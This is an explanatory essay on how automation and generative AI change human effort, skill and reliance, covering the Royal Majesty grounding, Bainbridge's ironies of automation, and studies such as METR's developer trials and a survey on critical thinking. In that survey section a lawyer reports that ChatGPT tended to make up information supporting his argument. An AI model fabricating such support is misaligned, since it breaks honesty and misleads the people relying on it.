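# How automation changes which human effort feels necessary, and how people take over machine assumptions

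## What changes for people when a machine takes over part of a task

Automation is the use of a machine to do part of a task that a person did or could do, from gathering information to acting on it. Examples include autopilots, the control systems of chemical plants, spelling checkers and chatbots. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and their equipment work together, have looked at the effects of automation since the 1940s. Much of their work concerns people who stay on after the machine arrives and whose job becomes watching it.

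In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board, under an autopilot that took its position from a satellite (GPS) receiver. The cable to the receiver's antenna came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and ignores wind and current. The autopilot could not detect the switch. For about 34 hours wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest while the displays on the bridge showed it on its planned track. The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

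The NTSB observed that a watch officer used to collect information about the ship's surroundings and use it to control the ship. On the Royal Majesty, the officers mainly watched equipment that did both. They still plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart could only match the displays. A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer testified that he regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far the ship had drifted by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. It suggested that after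 three and a half years of reliable service from the GPS, the officers may have believed that the traditional practice of using two independent sources "was not necessary".

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on several warning signs. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) retold the voyage from the crew's side and objected that a list of what people should have done does not explain what they did. The letters indicating dead reckoning were about one-sixth the size of the position digits, on a small screen behind a curtain. The audible alarm had lasted less than a second, during the busy hour of departure, and nothing afterwards looked wrong to the crew. The two accounts differ over blame, but in both, the officers had come to see an old precaution as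 unnecessary, and the equipment's record had given them some reason to think so.

### The four stages of a task

Dividing the task into stages helps to identify exactly what the machine had taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. To keep a ship on its track, for example, someone or something must first find out where the ship is, perhaps by taking bearings on a lighthouse or receiving satellite signals. The second stage is to compare that position with the planned track and work out how far wind and current have moved the ship. The third is to choose a new heading, and the fourth is to turn the rudder.

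Designers can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does and how far its work extends beyond gathering information into analysing it, deciding and acting. A GPS receiver on its own gathers information and leaves the officer to plot, decide and steer. An electronic map that shows the ship beside its track also takes over much of the analysis. The Royal Majesty's autopilot, in the mode its officers had selected, carried out all four stages, and the officers had to make sure it did so properly.

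Some researchers object to scales of this kind. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that it is often unclear which of two arrangements is the "higher" level, and that a real mission consists of many functions running at once, each with its own division of labour. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber, welcomed his suggestion that models based on human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four stages work well for describing what a machine does but are less reliable for predicting how people will respond to it.

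### The assumption that a machine simply replaces a person's share

The obvious view of automation is that it transfers work from person to machine, so that if a machine takes over four of a job's ten tasks, the person carries on with the other six as before. This replacement assumption has a respectable origin in the work of Paul Fitts, an American psychologist and a founder of human factors, who asked in 1951 which functions people should perform and which machines should. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, trace to him the lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" that engineers later used to divide up work.

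Bradshaw and his co-authors use the term "substitution myth" for the assumption that a machine can take over part of a task without changing the rest. They argue that automating part of a task creates new dependencies between that part and everything around it, which somebody has to manage. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that the main effect of automation is that people change their skills and routines to suit the machine. They say a tally of who does what misses this effect. Parasuraman and colleagues, who proposed the four-stage model, likewise wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

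Hollnagel and Dekker describe a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams who received a new computerised system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The system was meant to take over the display of blood pressure and other readings, but its default screens did not let the teams follow rapid changes in pressure. So before every operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window. No designer had planned this work. The teams grew so used to the resulting display that they called it the "normal" screen, though they had to set it up again each time.

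The same assumption, that a machine only fills a gap and leaves the rest of the job alone, can do far more damage when it governs training. Hollnagel and Dekker cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft carried software meant to smooth out differences from earlier 737s, and the manufacturer insisted that pilots who moved over from those models needed no new training. Under that assumption, there was no reason to tell pilots about the software. The pilots faced a nose-dive commanded by a system that nobody had told them existed.

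Sometimes the assumption is close enough to the truth. Bradshaw and colleagues allow that it can make sense to minimise human involvement in some factory jobs, and that a thermostat works well by itself as long as its task and surroundings stay within narrow limits. Problems arise when the machine may encounter conditions its designers did not foresee and a person has to deal with them.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

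*Ironies of Automation*, by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains what happens to people when a machine takes over part of their task. It deals mainly with process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. By an irony, Bainbridge meant a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

She argues that the designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove him. The operator is left with whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and little thought may have gone into supporting the person who does them. The operator's two main duties are to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone who can.

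Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. When novices try, the output swings back and forth around the target. Such skills, especially timing, fade without practice, so experts who have spent years watching a screen may have become novices again. When they step in, they will find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They also step in only when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

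An operator who takes over from a machine also needs two kinds of knowledge. One is a general understanding of the process, which lets them work out a response to an unfamiliar fault. People build this understanding by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it less readily the less often they use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The other is knowledge of what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do so. Human-factors researchers now use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of noticing a fault and taking over after a period of watching.

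Bainbridge argued that monitoring is harder than it looks. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down readings at intervals, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officers of the Royal Majesty did something very similar with their hourly fixes twelve years later. The deeper difficulty, which led Bainbridge to call monitoring "an impossible task", is that the company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and from more information than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was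 not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

Automation leaves the operator with work that only someone in continuous control of the process could do well, but it also takes away that control. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper, and some of her evidence is anecdotal. For example, she knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought this showed how much people value being sure that they can take over, but it could also be a sign of boredom, which she mentions too. The studies she cited had mixed results. In one pair of comparisons, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but overall control in a busy cockpit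 simulator was better with an autopilot. In another study, pilots on autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. She therefore claims that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder, depending on the task, the workload and the time available.

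*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. It also described a new irony. Cloud computing had made computing power so cheap that developers could bypass their companies' procedures, and the systems they built that way could be less dependable.

### How generative AI differs from a cockpit or a control room

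Bainbridge's operators were trained people in charge of one plant. In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) argue that generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, differs from that case in every respect. It covers all four stages at once. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to answer a letter from her landlord. The chatbot can look up the rules on deposits, work out how they apply, pick the strongest argument and write the reply, leaving her only to send it. Newer systems, known as agents, can also send it. Yang (2026) studied two Perplexity products, a conversational assistant and an agent, and reports that agents complete tasks on their own and that their users spend less time running the steps by hand.

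Unlike a pilot, the tenant has had no training with the tool, and she may know nothing about housing law. Rousse and Scapini observe that people who work with generative AI must often supervise work they could not do themselves, while remaining responsible for the result. This changes the basis of Bainbridge's argument, because her operators risked losing a skill they had once had, whereas some users of generative AI never had it.

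Generative AI also fails differently from earlier automation. An autopilot follows fixed rules, and even the Royal Majesty's receiver displayed a code when it lost its satellites. In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) describe systems that outdo people on some tasks and fail on others for reasons that are often opaque. They argue that expectations formed by working with predictable machines or human colleagues mislead users about these systems. The same request can produce different answers, and a wrong answer may be as well written as a correct one.

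Researchers therefore disagree about how far the older findings apply. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, see the old pattern returning as users move from producing work to evaluating it. They cite an experiment in which programmers using an early version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. The experimenters suspected that checking the generated code was the bottleneck. Models have improved enormously since, so the result is weak evidence of what a programmer would achieve today, though someone still has to decide whether to trust the code. Pak and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that researchers established the classical effects only in trained operators working within bounded fields, and that whether those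 effects persist, grow or change elsewhere is an open question.

Chatbot users may fare better than plant operators in some ways and worse in others. Much of what Bainbridge feared came from time pressure, when operators have only seconds or minutes to act on a process running out of control. She thought that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", and the tenant can take all evening over her letter. But faults in a well-run plant are rare and set off alarms, while any chatbot answer can contain a mistake without warning, and the reader may not know enough to notice it.

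Reports that people "do worse" with automation can refer to assisted performance (how well person and machine do together), unassisted performance (how well the person does without the machine) or comprehension (understanding a piece of work well enough to explain it, predict how it will behave, find its faults and change it). A fall in one does not imply a fall in the others. The Copilot group's unfinished tasks were a matter of assisted performance. A plant operator whose timing has worsened from lack of practice may still run the process well until the computer stops. A programmer may deliver generated code that works, and be able to write such code alone, yet be unable to explain why this particular program does what it does.

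## How people judge whether a task is worth their own effort

Suppose an accountant has software that can read, sort and total a client's receipts. If the software is accurate, she does not need to add anything up to get the right total. A trainee may still need to sort several hundred receipts himself, because that is how he learns which expenses the tax rules allow. The partner who signs the accounts needs to know enough about the receipts to explain the total to a tax inspector.

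Effort can therefore be necessary for three purposes: to get a result, to gain or keep an ability, and to be able to answer for the result. Better software reduces the effort needed to get the total. The trainee still has to sort just as many receipts before he can do it alone, and the software helps the partner only if she can easily find out how it arrived at its figure. On the Royal Majesty, copying coordinates from the GPS receiver put a position on the chart, but vouching for that position would have taken more effort.

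The accountant notices at once how tedious the receipts are. She will find out only months later what the trainee failed to learn, and the inspector may never come. So when people decide whether to do something by hand, the work needed to get the result is the easiest thing to take into account. Researchers have also mostly measured that work, as time or mental effort.

### The rule for delegating

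Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work of a task. The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed the subject in 2016, and later researchers have built on their account, in which people compare costs. A person hands a task over when

*expected cost of doing it oneself > expected cost of using the tool.*

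The cost of using a chatbot includes putting the request into words, waiting, reading the reply and deciding whether to believe it.

Wrong expectations lead people to delegate the wrong tasks. Suppose someone can add up a restaurant bill in 10 seconds in their head or 20 seconds with a chatbot. If they expect the chatbot to take 5 seconds, they will use it and lose 10 seconds. The same happens if they are right about the chatbot but think the sum would take them 30 seconds in their head. The opposite errors would make people do by hand what a machine could do faster. How well someone delegates therefore depends on their calibration, which is how closely their beliefs about their own or a machine's performance match the actual performance.

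A poor estimate does not always lead to a bad decision. Someone who expected software to save an hour on a tax return was still right to use it if it saved ten minutes. An error changes the decision only when it makes the worse option look better, which happens most easily on small tasks, where the options differ little.

### Predicted and actual savings on simple tasks

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied small tasks. They wrote 24 tasks that people can do unaided in under five minutes, in pairs of an easier and a harder variant. One pair was to name one Olympic medallist or five, and another was to add 27 + 56 or seven numbers. The researchers recruited a total of 2,691 participants for three studies through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

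In the study of time and effort, 600 people read descriptions of the tasks and predicted how long each would take and how much mental effort it would need, with and without AI. Another 1,001 people were randomly assigned to do the tasks alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated their own effort on a seven-point scale.

| | By hand | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
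| Actual time | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People expected an AI chatbot to save them almost a minute, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. They predicted their time without the chatbot well, but took twice as long with it as they had predicted. They also correctly predicted how little effort the task would take with the chatbot, but overestimated how much it would take without it.

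Most of the lost time went on writing prompts, which took participants 48.7 seconds, compared with 37.6 seconds for the reply, even though 41% of the prompts were pasted from the instructions. On the easy variants, people were slower with AI, taking 70.2 seconds compared with 60.2 without it. If easy and harder variants were equally common, people must have been roughly 25 seconds faster with AI on the harder ones, so even among these very short tasks, whether AI saved time depended on the task. The delay came from typing and reading, so a more capable model in the same chat window would not remove it, but a tool that acts without a typed request might.

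Yu and colleagues describe much of this AI use as inefficient, with no meaningful saving of time or effort. The effort ratings do not quite support that. Participants assigned to use AI reported less effort than those who worked alone, though the difference was smaller than others had predicted. Someone who would rather spend ten more seconds than think about a sum is not mistaken about their own preferences. In another of the studies, where participants could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who did not (2.11 against 1.99), but they may have used it for the tasks they found hard.

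The researchers also found that people used AI more often than they said they would. When asked how they would prefer to do the tasks, people chose AI for 33% of them. When 498 participants did the tasks with a chatbot directly below the answer box, they used it on 47%. The gap was wider on the easy variants, where people chose AI for 20% and used it on 38%. For five tasks, including 27 + 56, an average of about 2% of people said they would want AI, but between 21% and 54% used it.

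Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate their own reliance. They may be right, but different people gave the preferences and did the tasks, so the study can't show that any individual misjudged their own reliance. Stating a preference is also somewhat different from predicting what you will do, and a chatbot on the page is more tempting to use than one mentioned in a question. The researchers counted even a single prompt as use, and some participants only wanted to double-check an answer or see what the chatbot would do.

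Experience with AI did not seem to correct these beliefs. In the last study, 592 people were first assigned two tasks with AI, two tasks by hand, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand. They were also less likely to agree that working by hand was faster, although people who chose AI again took about seven seconds longer.

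People who started by hand were no less likely to use AI than those who started with the questionnaire, so the difference came from using the chatbot rather than from a couple of unaided tasks strengthening the habit of working alone. The effect lasted at least a few minutes, but whether it would last until the next day is unknown. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have carried on as they began out of inertia, and those who had just been required to use a chatbot twice may have thought they were supposed to keep using it.

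### What happens when the help disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how people work alone after using AI, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar, and both groups did three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

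The second experiment repeated the first with a short test beforehand. The third used reading-comprehension questions like those on American college entrance exams, five with AI available and three without. The results below are for the final problems, which participants worked on without AI.

| Experiment | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
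| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap of 17 percentage points in the first experiment is almost certainly too large. To ensure that everyone could handle basic fractions, the researchers removed people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass this filter by copying its answers. The filter removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group. Liu and colleagues point this out, and designed the second experiment to correct it. They filtered people on the pretest, which nobody took with AI, and removed about 12% of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar that vanished at the same moment as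 the AI group's, so that a sudden change of screen could not explain the result.

With those corrections, the gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points. It was still statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers looked only at people who had solved all three pretest problems. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was not significant. In the reading experiment, both differences were significant, and they held up when the researchers dropped the two weakest scorers from the AI group. The evidence for worse unassisted performance is therefore fairly good. The evidence that people gave up more readily is weaker, because the first experiment was flawed, the second was inconclusive and the third was small.

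Giving up is also hard to separate from not knowing how to solve a problem. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability, because wrong guesses carried no penalty. But the control group had just solved a dozen problems on its own and had seen the correct solution after every mistake. Participants who had copied answers had less practice and more reason to think that trying would be futile. Some of the harm may come from missed practice, as in a well-known experiment with school mathematics students. Skipped problems also counted as unsolved, so skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in problems solved in each experiment. The rest must come from wrong answers by people who did try.

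At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked participants who had AI how they had used it. The 61% who said they mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. This is only limited evidence in favor of assistants that give hints, because participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for hints may be more motivated to begin with. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems and could have missed a difference between them.

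The remaining 12% reported not using the AI, so they had worked under much the same conditions as the control group, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. Since help from AI cannot have caused that difference, it must come from chance or from the kind of person who ignores an offer of answers. The same could be true of some of the difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

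### A shifted reference point

Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who can do fractions may stop trying after ten minutes of help because the help changes their reference point, the time or effort they regard as normal for a task. A three-step fraction problem might take two minutes on paper. After a run of such problems that each took five seconds with help, two minutes seems long, even though the problem is no harder. The researchers compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to an improvement in their circumstances and then judge things against the new level.

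If this is right, delegation reinforces itself. Each task that someone hands over lowers the amount of effort that seems normal, so they expect the next unaided task to be harder. Under the rule for delegating, that makes the tool more attractive, even though the actual effort of doing the task stays the same. Liu and colleagues also propose a second process, in which people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they are capable of, and so misjudge whether an effort would be worthwhile.

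They tested neither. Their experiments recorded correct answers and skips, but not how long participants thought a problem should take or how hard it felt. Participants also did the final problems right after losing the AI, when their annoyance would have been strongest.

Yu and colleagues came closest to testing whether using AI makes unaided work feel harder. At the end of their last study, they asked people whether the tasks would take more mental effort by hand than with AI. If it does, people who had started with AI should have agreed more strongly, but they did not differ significantly from the others. Their view of which way was faster had shifted, though. Two short tasks may be too few to change anyone's sense of normal effort, and these participants still had access to the chatbot, but this is a null result on the point that matters most to the theory. People in that research did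 overestimate how hard the tasks would be by hand, as the theory would predict, but without a comparison to a time before they used AI, this could equally be the ordinary dread of a chore.

The idea of a reference point is therefore plausible but has little direct evidence. If it describes a real process, researchers should look for it in people who have used AI every day for months.

### Developers who would not work without AI

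METR, a nonprofit research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, came across such people by accident. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on open-source projects, software whose code anyone may read and use. They completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to the trial's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

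That slowdown occurred with early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, so it doesn't show what programmers gain from AI now. The programmers' error of judgement is more interesting, because they were experts who had done familiar work both with and without AI, and they still believed AI had sped them up.

METR began a second trial, with newer AI tools, in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI (METR, 2026).

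The 57 developers who remained provided data on more than 800 tasks. Ten of them had been in the first trial, and this time AI cut their time by an estimated 18% (confidence interval: a 38% cut to a 9% increase). For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4% (a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect. But the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI was expected to help most, so METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

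The refusals could mean that the developers' sense of effort had changed. One of them compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The walk is no longer than before, but it bothers people more once they are used to being driven. The developers could also pick tasks from their own projects, and METR paid them by the hour, so a slow task earned them more than a fast one, and something other than the pay put them off.

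The developers may equally have been right that AI now saves a great deal of time. Another developer admitted to leaving out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. If those figures are roughly correct, the time saved is enough to explain the choice without a theory about reference points, since the study's fee doesn't make up for the other work a developer could do in 18 hours. After interviewing and surveying the participants, METR attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of what AI could do. It also cites its own cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50.

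The two explanations are compatible, since a person can be right about the time and still mind the slow way more than they used to. It would help to know how accurate the developers' expectations were. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Their forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, which is an improvement on early 2025. The savings were still far less than tenfold, though the tasks most likely to show savings that large never entered the trial.

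Newer estimates are larger, and most come from weaker methods. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. On questions about value, the median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Respondents also said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for one month. METR warns that such answers may be inflated. Its own staff, who know about the misjudgements in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine the finished work in two of these cases, and was confident that both respondents had overstated their gains.

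Someone who works three times as fast with AI may produce less than three times the value, partly because reducing the effort a task takes changes which tasks seem worth doing. A researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon and report saving weeks of work, but without AI the researcher would never have built it. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, gives examples from colleagues there, such as redoing the statistics of an entire project for one sanity check. He also suspects that some people write more code with AI because it is fun. The rule for delegating assumes a fixed task and is used to decide who should do it. Here the tool has changed the list of tasks, so the time a task would have taken by hand is a poor measure of what anyone gained.

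Kwa tried to allow for this when estimating how much more researchers get done at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and nothing else about their work has sped up, a standard economic formula gives 2.8 times the output, which is eight to the power of one half. The figure drops to around 2 if AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function and speeds up routine code more than important code. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

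Two METR publications from November 2026 address the question less directly. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast a whole laboratory is progressing. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the assessors estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.1 to 2.9 times), and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5 to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. The design avoids asking anyone to work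 without AI, but it therefore can't show whether people who refuse to do so are right.

These figures make it likely that most of the developers who turned METR down were right about the direction of the effect, and that many of them exaggerated its size. A changed sense of effort may have added to their reluctance, but the only evidence for this is the Uber remark and a few others like it. Researchers could learn more by asking heavy and light users of AI to predict how long a task will take by hand, do it, and then say how hard it was. If the heavy users found the same work harder, and were no less skilled at it, their reference point would be the likely reason.

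Even a developer whose forecast is exact may leave out work that falls on somebody else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI tools for programming. Developers became more productive at coding, but when they used AI agents, part of the gain did not reach the firms' output because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back.

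## Where human effort moves when a task is automated

Labour-saving machines made extra work for people long before programmers had AI. Between 1920 and 1960, new appliances transformed the American household in what Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* calls an "industrial revolution in the home". Yet the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that women with these appliances spent as much time on housework as women had in the early decades of the century.

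Kirkus Reviews summed up the argument as "less work for father, more work for mother". The machines did get rid of drudgery. Nobody who cooks on a gas stove has to chop wood or empty ashes. But chopping wood had mostly been a job for men and boys, and the housewife still had to cook.

Standards of cleanliness also rose. Suppose the weekly wash takes eight hours by hand, or two hours as a single load in a machine. A housewife who does one load a week saves six hours. If her family comes to expect more clean clothes and she has to do four loads a week, she saves nothing.

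Household appliances gave women cleaner clothes and less painful backs, and hours alone are a poor measure of how hard someone's life is. According to The Roots of Progress' *More Work For Mother*, a short summary of her book, Cowan held that the technology made housework more productive and less physically demanding without reducing women's hours. The Kirkus reviewer nonetheless complained that she treated the open hearth and the microwave as equivalent. Some of the extra effort also brought something people wanted, since appliances seemed to put middle-class comfort within reach of working-class women.

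### Effort removed, moved and created

Workflow adaptation is the reordering of tasks, standards and responsibilities around a machine. It can remove effort, move it or create it. An accountant who uses software to read receipts no longer has to add them up. If her clients must now photograph every receipt, some of the work has moved to them. Telling the software how to classify a train ticket is new work.

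Timing only the accountant's work would capture the time she saves on adding up but miss the time her clients spend taking photographs. It could also understate how much effort automation saves. If clients start asking for accounts every month instead of every year, she may be as busy as ever, but each client gets twelve sets of accounts a year instead of one. The same is true of Cowan's laundry example.

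Generative AI tends to create work because its output is easy to reuse but hard to vouch for. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a paper on small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, points out that users are often unsure whether an output is correct, whether it suits their situation and who is accountable for it. This uncertainty changes what they have to coordinate, document and justify.

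### From producing to checking and overseeing

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe tasks they had used it for. Respondents gave 936 usable examples and reported, for each one, whether they had thought critically and whether six kinds of mental work had taken more or less effort than they would have without AI. The table excludes "not applicable" answers.

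| Mental work | Less effort | About the same | More effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Judging quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Lee and colleagues concluded from the written answers that effort had shifted in three ways. When people looked things up, they spent less effort finding information and more verifying it. A lawyer who asked ChatGPT for relevant laws found that it tended to make up information to support whatever he was arguing, so he had to check everything by hand. When people wanted a problem solved, their work became fitting the AI's answer into what they already had. One respondent found that changing generated code to match existing code took more effort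 than writing it would have. On larger tasks, people moved from doing the work to what the researchers call stewardship, which means putting their intentions into words, steering the AI and judging the result while remaining accountable for it.

By most respondents' accounts, AI removed much of the effort and added a smaller amount, mostly in checking, so the word "shift" may overstate the new work. In their written answers, 111 people mentioned that AI made information easier to find, and 56 mentioned the extra work of verifying it. Even judging quality, where complaints were most common, became easier in more than half of the examples.

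Some of the checking also moved to other people. One respondent who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT saw no need to think critically about the text because another part of the team verified and rewrote it. A survey of that writer alone would show a large drop in effort, though the colleagues' effort might have risen.

People reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to report it when they were confident that AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with roughly half the odds, so a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking at one level would correspond to about 43% at the next. The odds were about 30% higher for each point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, and about 36% higher for each point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's answer, though these two relationships were statistically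 weaker. A person's general trust in generative AI made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for confidence in the particular task.

Lee and colleagues do not claim to have shown that confidence in AI makes people careless. Frequent checking could also lower people's confidence, because they find more mistakes. Confidence may also be justified. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email has good reason to trust it and think about something else.

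### What people cannot report about their own effort

Lee and colleagues noticed that some respondents confused finding a task easier with finding it easier to think critically about the task, especially when they liked the AI's answer. A person who reported "less effort" could have thought just as hard with better support, left the thinking to the machine, or not thought much at all. These possibilities would affect the quality of the work very differently, but the effort ratings cannot distinguish between them.

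To give these ratings, respondents also have to compare their work with how they imagine the same task would go without AI. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on small tasks, people overestimated how much effort the task would take without AI. Regular AI users may find it particularly hard to remember how much effort such work takes.

Surveys are least reliable about the checks that people skip. A lawyer can report that verifying a citation took him ten minutes, but if he skips the check, he can't report any error he missed and may believe there was none. Lee and colleagues measured confidence but not competence, so their results can't show whether the people who trusted themselves were right to. To find out, researchers would have to examine finished work, or at least watch people doing it.

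### Planning and checking among developers in Bangladesh

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who used AI to write software, then observed 14 developers for 45 to 60 minutes each as they built a small web application with their own AI tools. Halfway through each session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the program. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which a person tells an AI agent what a program should do and lets it write the code.

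The developers put much of their effort into planning. They often kept the plan in a file in the project folder, where the agent could read it, rather than typing it into a chat. Several divided their plans into phases and made the agent wait for approval after each one. When the researchers asked what they would do differently with more time, those who answered wanted to plan more, write better prompts and test more thoroughly, and nobody wanted to write more code.

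Some teams also maintained a skill, a shared file of instructions to the agent on how the team named things and arranged its folders. Planning a program is old work in a new form, but writing these instructions is mostly new work. Latif and colleagues cite an analysis of 238 such files from real projects, in which over 99% had at least one recognised flaw and the average file had more than ten. One respondent who tried a ready-made skill got the wrong folder layout and inconsistent names. Others avoided skills because they paid for every word the agent processed, and it had to process the instructions each time.

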